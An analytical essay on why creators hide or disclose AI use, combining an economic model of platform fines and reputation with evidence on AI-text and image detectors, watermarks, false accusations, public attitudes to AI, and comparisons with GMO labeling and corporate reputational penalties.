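Creators below f₁ avoid AI, those between f₁ and f₂ conceal it, and those above f₂ disclose it. The poet avoids AI because her readers would value her work at almost nothing if they found out. The tutorial maker discloses because his viewers hardly care. Creators in between would lose enough by disclosing that they prefer to hide their AI use, but they don't stand to lose enough from exposure to give it up. If f₁ is higher than f₂, nobody conceals AI use.

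### When reputation acts alone

When the fine (p) is zero, creators face only a reputational penalty from the audience, with no regulator involved. The platform still has to run the detector and tell the audience the results.

In their charts, Wu and colleagues assume a 30 percent commission (r = 0.3), a production cost of 0.5, a detector that is right 60 percent of the time, and a k of 0.8, meaning that exposed work loses a further fifth of its value. Suppose AI halves the cost of production (δ = 0.5) and matches human quality (v = 1). A creator who works by hand makes 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. Concealing AI use earns 0.336f + 0.03 on average, and disclosing it earns 0.7f − 0.25. The cutoffs are f₁ = 0.17/0.336 ≈ 0.51 and f₂ = 0.28/0.364 ≈ 0.77, so about half of creators avoid AI, 26 percent conceal it and 23 percent disclose it.

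The table repeats the calculation for better AI and for an audience that takes away 70 percent of an exposed work's remaining value (k = 0.3) instead of 20 percent.

| AI quality (v) | Discount for concealment (k) | Avoid AI | Conceal | Disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 51% | 26% | 23% |
| 1.5 | 0.8 | 6% | 71% | 23% |
| 1 | 0.3 | 64% | 0% | 36% |
| 1.5 | 0.3 | 16% | 33% | 51% |

Better AI turns most of the people who had avoided it into concealers. It makes nobody more honest, because higher quality raises the earnings from disclosed and concealed work in the same proportion, so v cancels out of f₂ when there is no fine. A harsher reaction to concealment increases honesty, more than doubling the share who disclose when v is 1.5. Schilke and Reimann's participants trusted people less when their AI use was exposed than when they admitted it, but the effect on disclosure would depend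 heavily on how much less.

The audience in the model is also very trusting. In the second row of the table, 71 percent of creators conceal their AI use and the detector misses 40 percent of them, so more than four in five unlabeled works are made with AI. The audience still pays full value for every unlabeled work. Grossman's buyers would have stopped paying full value at a much lower share.

### The fine a platform would choose

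A platform could end concealment with a large enough fine. On a scale where a handmade work earns 1 before commission, the fine would have to be about 0.11 at v = 1 and 0.44 at v = 1.5. It is larger at v = 1.5 because hiding good AI work pays better than hiding mediocre AI work.

Wu and colleagues find that the platform's own best fine eventually goes the other way.

| AI quality (v) | Fine that ends concealment | Fine that earns the platform most | Creators who still conceal under that fine |
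|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0% |
| 1.5 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 21% |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0 | 77% |

The platform earns commission on what audiences pay, and audiences pay less for work they know is AI-made. While AI is mediocre, a fine keeps weak AI work from replacing better human work. Once AI is good, each exposure lowers the price of a valuable product and reduces the platform's commission. With these numbers, the platform's best fine is zero once v passes about 1.88.

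By then the platform would prefer to have no disclosure rule. Wu and colleagues conclude that a platform gains from requiring disclosure only when AI's quality and cost savings are both moderate. At v = 1.5, the platform in this example would already earn about 2 percent more by dropping the rule and labeling only what its detector catches. A platform that promises to police AI use may therefore lose interest in doing so as the technology improves, even if its audience cares as much as before.

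The model counts the platform's profit, the creators' profit and the quality of the content. It leaves out effects on people outside the transaction, such as a politician whose face appears in a forged video. If the forgery is convincing and popular, it counts as high-quality content.

### When creators have a future to lose

Creators in the model make a single work and leave, so they lose only part of that work's value if exposed. Most real creators hope to sell again. Klein and Leffler's reasoning about repeat customers can extend the example to them, since losing future earnings deters a creator in the same way as a fine.

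When v is 1.5 and k is 0.8, the creator with the most to gain from concealment has an f of 0.43. She makes 0.2 honestly and an average of 0.386 by concealing, a gain of 0.186. Because she has a 60 percent chance of exposure, she will stay honest if exposure costs her at least 0.186/0.6 = 0.31 in future profit. At 5 percent interest between one work and the next, that is equivalent to losing 0.0155 on every later work, or about 8 percent of what she makes honestly. If she expects to make only five more works, she would have to lose more than a third of her profit on each.

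Repeated dealings could therefore deter hidden AI use as effectively as a large fine, provided that audiences remember and creators cannot change their names. A romance novelist with 21 pen names is closer to the one-period model, because the novelist can switch to another name after being caught.

Hidden AI use can also be detected later, because published work stays available. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 72 AI models could tell if a person or an AI had written a document. When judging the prose, OpenAI's GPT-4o, from 2024, scored 55 percent, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 94 percent. A novelist whose AI use escaped detection in 2024 may therefore be caught now. But creators also learn from experience, as artists did when they worked out how their platform checked files.

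A detector deters a creator only to the extent that she believes it is accurate. *What Shapes Writers' Decisions to Disclose AI Use?* (2025) notes that penalties do not always lead writers to disclose, partly because some expect nobody to detect their AI use.

### How well detectors recognize AI text

Wu and colleagues cite research from 2023 to support their view that good detectors are often less than 80 percent accurate. That figure is out of date for text written entirely by AI. Desai and colleagues found that, across more than 36,000 documents, Pangram and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon each caught 97 percent of such text. Pangram flagged none of the 9,687 English texts written by people, and Gemini flagged one. One of the researchers works for Pangram's maker, but Pangram also raised few false alarms in other tests.

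Detection is harder when AI imitates a particular writer. In June 2026 the research group Epoch AI tested three commercial detectors on 500-word passages. The detectors missed at most 1 percent of the passages that AI wrote from a simple prompt. When the AI had read five samples of an author's work and copied the style, Pangram missed 10 percent, GPTZero 11 percent and Originality.ai 18 percent. For scientific writing, all three missed about a quarter or more.

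The choice of AI model can matter even more. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, had 23 AI model versions rewrite 4,000 scientific abstracts published before ChatGPT. They trained detectors on each company's older versions and tested them on the next version. Most new versions were easy to catch, but detection fell to 27 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5 and to 4 percent for Meta's Muse-Glimmer. Those two models differed most from their predecessors in vocabulary.

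Nakajima and Mizuno also sent 400 rewrites from each version to Pangram. It missed 6.5 percent of those by GPT-5 and 80 percent of those by Muse-Glimmer. Pangram has since replaced the detector they tested, and abstracts are hard to classify because they are short and formulaic. Still, β evidently depends on which model the creator used, and it can drop suddenly when a company releases a new one.

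Mixed authorship causes a different problem, because a detector's score cannot show whether a writer had an idea and asked AI to polish it or had AI do everything. Desai and colleagues found that the best AI models recognized AI prose about 80 percent of the time when the ideas came from a person, a category that included human texts with very light AI edits. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) tested two detectors on published abstracts whose wording an AI model had improved. The detectors flagged 38 to 80 percent of them as AI, depending on the detector and the period. The researchers also report that software sold to disguise AI text defeats both detectors almost completely. An audience that wants to punish only writers who had AI do everything will therefore often punish those who used it to polish their own ideas.

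### Images, watermarks and provenance records

Image detectors are much weaker on the pictures that matter most to the public. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *WildAIGC-Bench*, collected 600 AI-generated or AI-edited images that had circulated online, many as evidence for claims about the news, and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. They tested 24 detectors, whose average accuracy across the two groups ranged from 50 percent, no better than chance, to 79 percent. The best detector, Gemini 3.8 Flash, caught 60 percent of the AI images and wrongly flagged 1.6 percent of the photographs. Another caught two thirds of the AI images but also flagged half of the photographs. Small edits to real photographs were especially hard to detect.

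AI companies can make detection easier by marking what their systems produce. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains one method. A language model often has several equally good next words, such as "grey" and "overcast," and picks one at random. With a watermark, a secret key and the preceding words determine the pick. Readers notice nothing, but anyone with the key can check whether a text's words match the picks the key would have produced.

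A watermark match is stronger evidence in a longer text. When Claude only corrects someone's grammar, the watermark is barely detectable because nearly all the words are still the writer's own. That could spare some of the people whom ordinary detectors flag for light editing. But the key can detect only Claude's text, a full rewrite removes the watermark, and a match doesn't show whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited it.

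Images can also carry a provenance record, which is signed information in the file about how the image was made. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) acknowledges that screenshots, resizing and ordinary uploads can destroy this record, so the company now adds an invisible watermark too. If its checking tool finds neither, the result is inconclusive. According to The Decoder, researchers at Microsoft found that only 20 of 60 combinations of provenance records, watermarks and digital fingerprints could establish a file's origin with high confidence.

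Platforms often ignore the marks that survive. In March 2026, a reporter for the news site Indicator posted more than 200 AI images and videos on five platforms that had promised to label such content. LinkedIn and Pinterest labeled 67 percent, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labeled 15 of 105 images. This was mostly an improvement on Indicator's first audit, in October 2025, when the platforms correctly labeled about a third of 516 posts. One cause of the missing labels, according to the press standards body IPTC, is that some platforms do not read the type of record that Meta attaches to its images. In August 2026, Indicator looked for public detection tools from 13 AI companies and found none from seven of them.

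### What realistic accuracy does to concealment

These results can replace the 60 percent in the example. The table keeps AI quality at 1.5, k at 0.8 and the fine at zero.

| Work being checked | Chance of detection | Creators who conceal |
|---|---|---|
| Text written entirely by AI | 97% | 0% |
| A person's ideas in AI prose | 80% | 20% |
| AI images in circulation, best detector | 60% | 71% |
| Abstracts rewritten by Muse-Glimmer | 20% | 95% |

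Wu and colleagues assume a detector that is right more than half the time, so the last figure lies outside their range, but the same payoffs apply. In this example, reputation alone would end concealment if detectors were more than 87 percent accurate, or more than 74 percent accurate if AI work were only as good as human work. Text detectors can now exceed both thresholds under good conditions, but image detectors exceed neither.

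However, every row applies only if someone checks every work and publishes the result. If a detector catches 97 percent of AI text but is run on only one work in ten, a concealer's chance of exposure is under 10 percent, and 98 percent of creators would conceal. Cost is a weak excuse for a large platform not to check. Desai and colleagues put the price of checking 1,000 documents at $27 with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and $376 with Pangram. But in the model, a platform may prefer not to know, and an individual reader has little reason to pay for a check that mostly benefits other readers.

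### People whom detectors wrongly accuse

Wu and colleagues assume that a detector misclassifies human work and AI work at the same rate. If β is 0.6, it would wrongly flag 40 percent of human creators. They also assume that these creators appeal successfully and at no cost, so the mistakes do no harm.

Suppose instead that a wrongly flagged creator loses a fifth of her revenue. At v = 1, the average profit from working by hand falls from 0.2 to 0.144. The share of creators who avoid AI drops from 51 to 34 percent, and the share who conceal it rises from 26 to 43 percent. If creators can be punished for using AI even when they haven't used it, some will use it for the savings.

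The best text detectors are far more accurate than that. They err in the opposite direction from the model, missing some AI text but almost never flagging human text. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, found that only Pangram could keep false alarms to 0.5 percent without losing accuracy. But audiences don't always use the best detector. BFI's 2025 summary of the study reports that open-source tools misclassified up to 78 percent of human text. In Epoch AI's test, Originality.ai flagged 16 of 165 passages of human fiction. If a prize received 1,000 stories, 50 of them by AI, a tool with that error rate would flag about 92 human stories. Even if it also caught all 50 AI stories, nearly two thirds of the stories it flagged would be human.

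Users can also create false alarms by reading too much into a result. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero on essays submitted before ChatGPT existed. The detector rarely labeled them "AI," but its false alarm rate rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted "mixed" and low-confidence results.

Often no one can tell afterward whether an accusation was false. Karr and colleagues found that two detectors flagged none of the original abstracts from 2013 to 2015 but 9 to 15 percent of those from 2023 to 2025. Some of the recent authors had presumably used AI. But Pangram flagged 27 percent of recent abstracts in theology and 2 percent in chemistry, and the researchers found that texts with more long words and academic vocabulary scored higher. A theologian who writes that way without AI can't easily prove it.

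In May 2026, a regional winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize was accused of using AI after Pangram labeled the story AI-generated. *Granta*, the magazine that had published it, asked Claude for an opinion and was widely mocked. The author was cleared of misconduct and went on to win the overall prize. The Authors Guild warns that a false alarm can lose a writer a contract as well as a reputation. Some of its members have changed their style to sound less like AI, even though they may never have used it. As a result, readers get prose that the writers would not otherwise have chosen.

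## Whether the penalty shrinks as AI becomes common

Wu and colleagues' model treats each audience's acceptance of AI as fixed, but people may become more tolerant as AI becomes common. Greater tolerance would not necessarily make creators more honest. In the model's first example, acceptance ranged evenly from 0 to 1, and 26 percent of creators concealed their AI use. If acceptance instead ranged from 0.5 to 1, 53 percent would conceal it, 46 percent would disclose it and 1 percent would avoid AI. Most creators would no longer fear exposure enough to give up AI, but many would still lose too much by disclosing their use. Concealment would end only if every audience's acceptance rose above 0.77.

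### Two decades of experiments

The best evidence that people are becoming more tolerant comes from a meta-analysis, *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025). It pools 440 results from experiments on how consumers respond to AI, with 76,142 participants. On average, people responded slightly worse to AI than to a human (Cohen's d = –0.21). The table shows the average by the year the studies appeared.

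| Years | Results | All responses | Judgments of competence | Feelings | Behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2010 | 14 | –0.33 | –0.51 | –0.09 | –0.71 |
| 2010–14 | 29 | –0.47 | –0.40 | –0.72 | no data |
| 2015–19 | 97 | –0.42 | –0.31 | –0.60 | –0.32 |
| 2020–23 | 300 | –0.12 | 0.02 | –0.17 | –0.19 |

In the latest period, people thought AI about as competent as humans, but still liked it less and were less willing to use it or buy from it. The evidence that the gap between AI and humans has narrowed is much clearer for feelings and competence than for behavior, which matters most for a reputational penalty. The 2015–19 figure for behavior is so imprecise that the change from –0.32 to –0.19 could easily be due to chance.

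The averages show little decline in resistance until 2019 and then one large drop. Esade's *Not all AI is created equal*, a summary by the business school where Valenzuela teaches, instead describes a steady decline, especially since 2022. The newest studies appeared in 2023, too early to show much about how people reacted once ChatGPT was in wide use.

The effects also vary widely around the average. Zehnle and colleagues' 95 percent confidence interval for the average runs from –0.29 to –0.14, but their prediction interval, which estimates where the true effect in a new, similar study would fall, runs from –1.20 (strong rejection of AI) to 0.78 (strong preference for it). If the true effects follow a bell curve, about a third of them favor AI.

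Aversion varies so much that the average can change because researchers study different things. The aversion was –0.45 in law and public safety and –0.12 in operations and management. If neither figure changed but the share of experiments about law fell from half to a tenth, the average would shrink by almost half, from about –0.29 to –0.15, without anyone becoming more tolerant. This may explain some of the improvement after 2019, since the technologies and tasks in the experiments changed along with the public.

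Laboratory experiments might also exaggerate the aversion. Zehnle and colleagues report smaller effects in more realistic studies. For example, the average effect was –0.16 when participants' choices had real consequences for them and –0.22 otherwise, but that difference could be chance. Only 21 of the 440 results came from field settings, and their average of –0.25 was no smaller than the rest.

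Most importantly, these experiments mainly measured reactions to AI itself, but a reputational penalty falls on the person or company that used it. Schilke and Reimann's participants trusted an AI system working alone more than a person who used AI for the same task. People could therefore come to accept AI and still think less of a professor who grades with it.

### Tasks where people prefer AI

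A separate meta-analysis by Jackson Lu and his co-authors, described in MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025), helps explain why reactions vary so much. It pooled 163 studies, covering more than 82,000 reactions to AI in 93 kinds of decision, and found that people prefer AI to a human only if they think the AI is more capable and the task does not call for personal treatment. People tend to favor AI for detecting fraud or sorting large datasets, but resist it in therapy, job interviews and medical diagnosis, where they want to be recognized as individuals.

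If this is right, better AI will reduce the penalty much more for some tasks than for others. A bank that uses AI to spot stolen cards may already gain by disclosing it. A warehouse director who has ChatGPT draft a dismissal letter probably won't, even if the letter is well written. Molnar, who worked with Zhu on a study of AI-written emails, told PsyPost (*People remain blissfully ignorant of AI use in everyday messages*) that people don't want AI-generated apologies "no matter how polished they are."

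Lu and his co-authors also found that people preferred AI more often in countries with lower unemployment. Lu suggests that people who fear being replaced by AI are less likely to accept it. If he is right, a recession or a wave of layoffs blamed on AI could increase the penalty even as the technology improves.

### Opinion polls that repeat a question

Polls that ask the same question every year can show whether attitudes soften as use grows. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, has asked since 2021 whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more excited or more concerned. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports the results, including those from a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults. The table gives the percentage who were more concerned than excited.

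| Year | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 |
| 2022 | 38 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 |
| 2023 | 52 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 |
| 2024 | 51 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 |
| 2025 | 50 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| 2026 | 52 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |

The share of adults concerned about AI jumped between 2022 and 2023, as ChatGPT became famous, and has stayed at about half since. Meanwhile, the share of American workers who use AI in their jobs has risen from 16 percent in 2024 to 21 percent, according to Pew findings cited by The Next Web (2026).

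Overall concern is flat, but since 2023 it has risen by 13 percentage points among adults under 30 and fallen by 12 points among those aged 50 to 64. Esade, citing the polling company Ipsos, had described the young as far more comfortable with AI and the old as distrustful. Most adults under 30 use chatbots, yet their concern has grown, which suggests that using AI isn't enough to make people accept it. They are as likely to say that chatbots hurt their creativity as that chatbots help it.

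People can be concerned about AI in daily life without thinking less of a newspaper that uses it. Much of the concern is about work. In 2026, 71 percent of adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64 percent in 2024. A graduate worried about jobs might boycott a company that replaced its illustrators with AI, or might use AI for job applications and forgive others who do the same. The poll still rules out the simplest argument for a shrinking penalty, which is that the public is growing calmer about AI in general.

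Recent experiments also give little sign that the penalty has gone. Raj and colleagues found a penalty for creative writing that held throughout their experiments, though these spanned at most about three years because they used ChatGPT. Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins (2026) tested 547 people and found what they call a clear "AI penalty," both for messages AI had written entirely and for messages it had helped write.

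A German experiment seems to conflict with this. *Marking an informational text as AI-generated does not influence its ratings* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that an AI label on a short text about nutrition made little difference to readers' ratings. But only about 42 percent of those who saw the labeled text said it had mentioned a source, so readers may not have objected to AI, or many may have overlooked the label. If labels become as common as cookie notices, more people may overlook them, and the penalty would shrink even if readers still objected to AI.

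### Familiarity and better quality

People who know AI well sometimes reward disclosure. Machine-learning experts in *LLM or Human?* (2026) rated research summaries higher for trust and quality when they learned that AI had been involved, whatever its role. The researchers suggest that scientists increasingly regard disclosure as a professional norm, so a writer who discloses AI use seems honest. Disclosure may also let readers concentrate on the content instead of searching the text for signs of AI.

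Many of these experts already favored disclosure, so their norms may matter more than their familiarity with AI. Other evidence supports this reading. Although Luo and colleagues' chatbot lost fewer sales among customers with more experience of AI, Schilke and Reimann found that even participants who often used AI distrusted people who disclosed using it. A profession that expects its members to disclose AI use could therefore reduce the penalty for doing so before the general public changes its mind, though clients and readers outside the profession might still object.

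Better quality could also reduce the penalty by removing the fear of errors. In some experiments in Zehnle and colleagues' meta-analysis, researchers told participants how well the AI performed. The aversion was –0.53 when AI did worse than the human, –0.23 when it did equally well and –0.11 when it did better, though the last figure was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Performance evidently matters, but people still preferred the human when told that both did the job equally well, and fewer errors would not remove that part of the penalty.

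The penalty also depends on which human people compare the AI with. The aversion was –0.27 when the alternative was a human expert and 0.01 when the human was not an expert. A small business that replaces an amateur designer with AI may therefore lose less than one that replaces a professional. Creative writing seems to be an exception, because Raj and colleagues found a penalty even though the supposed human author was usually an amateur.

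Better AI also makes it harder to know whom to penalize. SMC España's *Las personas apenas distinguen los mensajes políticos generados por IA* (2026) describes a study in which 1,122 people tried to distinguish real social media posts about the 2024 US presidential debate from AI-written ones. They identified the AI posts in 58.6 percent of comparisons, not much better than guessing. If AI quality improves faster than tolerance of AI use grows, users may face the penalty less often because audiences seldom recognize that they used AI.

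### When only some people use AI

The size of the penalty may depend on how many other people use AI. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues, 2026) summarizes earlier experiments with Airbnb host profiles. People had written every profile, but the researchers told some participants that AI had written them. A supposedly AI-written profile reduced participants' trust in the host only if they thought they were reading a mixture of human and AI profiles. Researchers call this the replicant effect.

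One possible explanation is that AI use reveals something about a host only if other hosts behave differently. Suppose 30 out of 100 hosts are careless, and careless hosts start using AI sooner. At first, 15 careless hosts and 5 careful ones use it. Later, all 30 careless hosts and 60 careful ones use it.

| Hosts who use AI | Careless hosts among AI users | Careless hosts among the others |
|---|---|---|
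| 20 | 75% | 19% |
| 90 | 33% | 0% |
| 100 | 30% | nobody left |

At first, a guest has good reason to avoid hosts who use AI. Once 90 of the 100 hosts use it, those 90 are hardly more careless than hosts in general, so an AI label is no longer much of a warning. But the 10 who still write their own profiles are all careful, and a guest might pay extra to stay with one of them. The penalty for using AI would then remain mainly as a premium for hosts who could prove they didn't use it.

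The replicant effect is a reason to expect the penalty to last as long as many people still work without AI. Many still do in the United States, where about half of adults do not use chatbots. Dibia describes Amazon as this kind of mixed market, because shoppers know AI wrote some of the books but cannot check which.

*Generative AI and Perceptual Harms* (2024) lists chats, online dating and email as other settings where people trusted each other less once they suspected AI, but it uses the term "replicant effect" more loosely, for any loss of trust that follows suspicion of AI. Those results do not show that the loss would disappear if everyone used AI. The Airbnb experiments are better evidence that it would, although participants who saw only AI profiles had no human ones to compare them with. Travelers who had spent years dealing with human hosts might trust AI profiles less than those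 participants did.

### Suspicion of work without a label

As AI becomes common, people might start to suspect its use everywhere. The penalty for disclosing it would then shrink, because people who said nothing would no longer get full credit for their work. In Zhu and Molnar's experiment, participants who learned that AI had written the email rated Alex 1.37 points lower than those who were told nothing, but only 1.07 points lower than those who were told that either Alex or AI might have written it. Suspicion reduced the penalty for disclosure by about a fifth without making anyone more tolerant of AI.

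So far, people rarely seem to suspect that ordinary writing came from AI. In Katie Couric Media's *Most People Don't Realize When a Personal Message They Receive Was Written*, Molnar writes that even people who write with AI mostly do not consider that a personal message might come from it. *The disclosure dilemma* (2025), a 1,500-person experiment on public health messages, also found that readers did not suspect AI in professional-quality text unless someone told them.

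Some people, however, look for AI. For *The rise of AI suspicion*, De Vos (2026) interviewed Jaron Mink, a computer scientist at Arizona State University. Mink and his collaborators analyzed more than 13,000 posts and 222,000 comments from two Reddit communities where members judge whether pictures, videos and other media are AI-made. People who join such a community are more suspicious than most, but their accusations can reach a much wider audience, as the anonymous post about Orélien's novel did.

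Widespread suspicion would also fall unevenly. Participants in the study of debate posts tended to attribute posts with a negative tone to humans and posts with a positive tone to AI. A politician who writes cheerful posts without help might therefore attract more suspicion than a rival who has AI write angry ones.

Labels can make people trust unlabeled work more. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two survey experiments in which 11,044 people evaluated political news posts. When labels appeared on only some of the AI images, participants thought the unlabeled images more authentic. Mitrevska and colleagues note a similar effect for warnings about disputed claims, which persisted even after researchers explained to participants how the warnings worked. Buyers in Du and colleagues' study of an art platform likewise valued unlabeled pictures more once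 the platform began labeling automatically.

When a platform labels some AI work, it may keep the penalty for disclosure large by reassuring people that unlabeled work is human-made. Without labels, the penalty might shrink as people grew more suspicious of all work, but that suspicion would also hurt honest human creators.

### Labels on genetically modified food

Vermont's labels on genetically modified food offer a rare chance to see how the public reacts when an unpopular technology must be labeled. The state required the labels from July 1, 2016. A federal law replaced the rule 27 days later, but the labels stayed on many packages for months.

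Kolodinsky and Lusk (2018), in *Mandatory labels can improve attitudes toward genetically engineered food*, compared 7,871 survey responses from Vermont and the rest of the country, using the same difference-in-differences method that Wang and Liang later used for Kickstarter. After the labels appeared, opposition to genetically engineered food in Vermont fell by 0.28 points on a five-point scale, relative to the rest of the country.

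The study's best-known figure, a 19 percent drop in opposition, comes from a model that allows Vermont and the rest of the country to follow separate trends. Opposition in Vermont had been rising before the labels, and the model assumes it would have kept rising without them. The simpler estimate of 0.28 points is a drop of about 7 percent.

| Survey | Vermont | Rest of the US | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
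| March 2014 | 3.74 | 3.19 | 0.55 |
| March 2015 | 3.78 | 3.34 | 0.44 |
| March 2016 | 4.01 | 3.16 | 0.85 |
| November 2016 (after labels) | 3.47 | 3.36 | 0.11 |
| March 2017 (after labels) | 3.72 | 3.19 | 0.53 |

Even that figure depends heavily on two surveys, one taken just before the labels appeared, when the gap was unusually large, and one a few months after, when it was unusually small. By March 2017 the gap was almost the same as three years earlier. The labels may have reassured people for a while, or Vermonters may have been more worried than usual in early 2016.

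The two groups also answered different questions. Interviewers phoned Vermonters and asked whether they supported or opposed genetically modified organisms in the food supply. People elsewhere answered an online question about whether such food worried them as a health hazard over the next two weeks. Kolodinsky and Lusk argue that the difference cancels out because each group got the same question throughout. But it cancels out only if news about food would have changed the answers to both questions equally.

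Another 2018 survey, however, found that the federal government's proposed label increased consumers' concern, according to Quality Assurance Magazine's *New study shows GE labeling reduces consumer opposition*. Respondents had not yet seen that label in shops, whereas Vermonters had seen theirs on real food. Experiments that show people an unfamiliar AI label might likewise overstate the long-run penalty.

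The comparison with AI works best for products that people judge by the result. Shoppers who bought labeled cereal could find that it tasted the same and that nothing bad happened. But a reader who thinks novelists should do their own writing isn't reassured by enjoying an AI-written novel. Vermont's labels also applied to an ingredient in thousands of products, so they gave shoppers little reason to think any one company had been lazy. The surveys measured opinions of the technology, not whether people bought more or less of the labeled food.

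### An experiment that could settle the question

Researchers could find out whether the penalty is shrinking by repeating the same experiment every year with new participants from the same population. They would tell one group that AI wrote a story, another that a person wrote it, and a third nothing about the author, then ask all three to rate it. If the gap between ratings under the AI and human labels narrowed, people would be growing more tolerant of AI. If ratings of the unlabeled story instead fell toward those of the story labeled as AI-written, more people would be suspecting that unlabeled work came from AI.

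A few additions would help explain any change. Researchers could tell some participants that almost every writer uses AI and others that few do, which would test the replicant effect. They could also tell some participants that experts had found the AI's work as good as a professional's, which would show how much of the penalty comes from expecting poor work. A second story, written each year by a current AI model, would show how audiences respond to the technology as it improves. The researchers should also check who noticed the label, and offer a real subscription or book for sale to measure lost sales as well as lower ratings.

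The experiment would have to be large. If the penalty fell from a Cohen's d of 0.2 to 0.1 over five years, researchers would need about 3,100 people in each group each year to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the change by comparing the first year with the last. Comparing small studies from different years could easily miss a drop of that size.

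## What audience penalties miss and what disclosure laws add

A reputational penalty does little good, even if it never shrinks, when audiences rarely learn of AI use, cannot easily punish it, or punish harmless and harmful use alike. The table compares the main cases on these points.

| Case | How the audience learns | Who can punish | What AI users lost | Did harmful use cost more? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
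| Election campaigns | Labels, obvious fakes, news reports | Voters, few of whom will switch parties | Trust in little-known candidates; no clear loss of votes | Hardly |
| Newspapers | Mostly through errors | Subscribers and editors | Some trust; a few writers lost work | Yes, when errors gave the AI away |
| Novels from publishers | Readers' suspicions, detectors, journalists | Publishers and prize juries | Contracts and prizes | No sign of it among readers |
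| Self-published novels | Rarely | Readers, one pen name at a time | Little | No |
| Kickstarter projects | Compulsory disclosure | Backers, before they pay | About 40 percent of funds | Heavy use cost more than light use |
| Sales chatbots | The chatbot identifies itself | Customers, by ending the conversation | From nothing to 80 percent of sales | Not tested |
| Service chatbots | Usually obvious | Customers who can easily leave | Goodwill, but few customers | Bad chatbots annoyed people more |
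| Freelance work | The client asks or guesses | The client | Up to a fifth of trust, if admitted | No; even useful AI advice counted against workers |

Losses were largest where people learned of the AI before committing, as Kickstarter backers and some sales customers did. They were also large where one cautious company controlled a writer's access to readers. Self-published novelists avoid these losses because their readers do not know about the AI. Banks avoid them even though their customers know, because leaving would mean moving their accounts.

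The last column is the weakest. Kickstarter backers gave less to projects that relied heavily on AI, but heavy use can be harmless, and a single forged sentence can do great damage. Penalties matched the harm more closely at newspapers, because invented books and quotations revealed the AI use. An editor who catches those mistakes usually avoids exposure as well.

### Firms that cheat customers and firms that harm outsiders

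Economists have studied reputational penalties for companies that break the law. They measure how far a firm's share price moves, relative to the market, when its misconduct becomes public, then subtract what the firm must pay in fines and compensation. They attribute the rest to a damaged reputation, which leads investors to expect lower earnings because customers and lenders will trust the firm less.

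In *The Reputational Penalty Firms Bear from Committing Criminal Fraud*, Karpoff and Lott (1993) studied how much share value firms lost after corporate fraud. The University of Washington reports that the firms lost an average of $60.8 million, and that fines, restitution and other legal costs accounted for only 5.5 percent of that loss.

*Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) used cleaner data. British financial regulators at the time didn't disclose an investigation until they had established misconduct and set the fine, so investors learned of all three at once. The researchers kept 40 of the 341 announcements made between 2001 and early 2011, excluding, for example, those where the news had leaked or other announcements made the effect hard to isolate. In 26 of the 40, the firm had wronged its customers or investors, for instance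 by selling them unsuitable mortgage investments. In the other 14, it had harmed outsiders, for instance by failing to guard against money laundering.

| Average, as a share of the firm's market value | Customers or investors harmed | Outsiders harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Change in share value | –2.62% | +0.24% |
| Fine and compensation | 0.31% | 0.19% |
| Reputational loss | 2.31% | None |

Armour and colleagues' best-known finding is that reputational losses were about nine times the fines. This compares the average reputational loss across all 40 cases, 1.41 percent, with the fine alone, 0.15 percent. The loss was about five times the fines and compensation combined.

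Fourteen cases are too few to show that firms suffer no reputational loss when they harm outsiders. By a rough calculation from the published figures, the loss could be as high as almost 2 percent. The gap between the two groups is better established, at 2.8 percentage points, or 1.5 after adjusting for the firm's size, the size of the fine and other differences. Armour and colleagues also note that a study of a larger set of corporate lawsuits found smaller reputational losses than earlier work, perhaps because it included less serious cases.

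Pollution is the clearest example of harm to outsiders. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that polluters lost share value, but only about as much as their legal penalties would explain. The asset manager Mirova, summarizing the paper, puts the reputational part at around a fifth of the loss, too little to distinguish from zero. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, reproduced the result and found the same in newer data.

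In VoxEU's *Regulatory sanctions and reputational damage in financial markets*, Armour, Mayer and Polo conclude that fines should be much larger for harm to outsiders, because such harm brings no reputational penalty on top of the fine. People who buy from a polluter, for example, usually still get what they paid for. When firms in the study cheated customers, most of the penalty was reputational, but the law still had a role, because a regulator had investigated each case and published what it found.

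### A forged video and a corrected paragraph

A campaign that forges a video of its opponent is in much the same position as the polluter, because the opponent was never going to vote for it and so has no vote to withhold. The campaign's supporters could punish it, but the forgery did them little harm, and Jungherr and colleagues found that partisans recognized such deception by their own side without rating the party lower. Voters who believed the video are also victims, but they can punish the campaign only if they learn it was forged and are willing to switch parties.

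The victim of a fake intimate image has even less power. She is not a customer of the app that made it, and the app's customers got what they wanted. Exposing the app might even bring it more business. The EU has responded with a ban instead of a labeling requirement. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists AI systems that generate sexually explicit or intimate content without consent among nine prohibited practices, and the ban took effect in December 2026.

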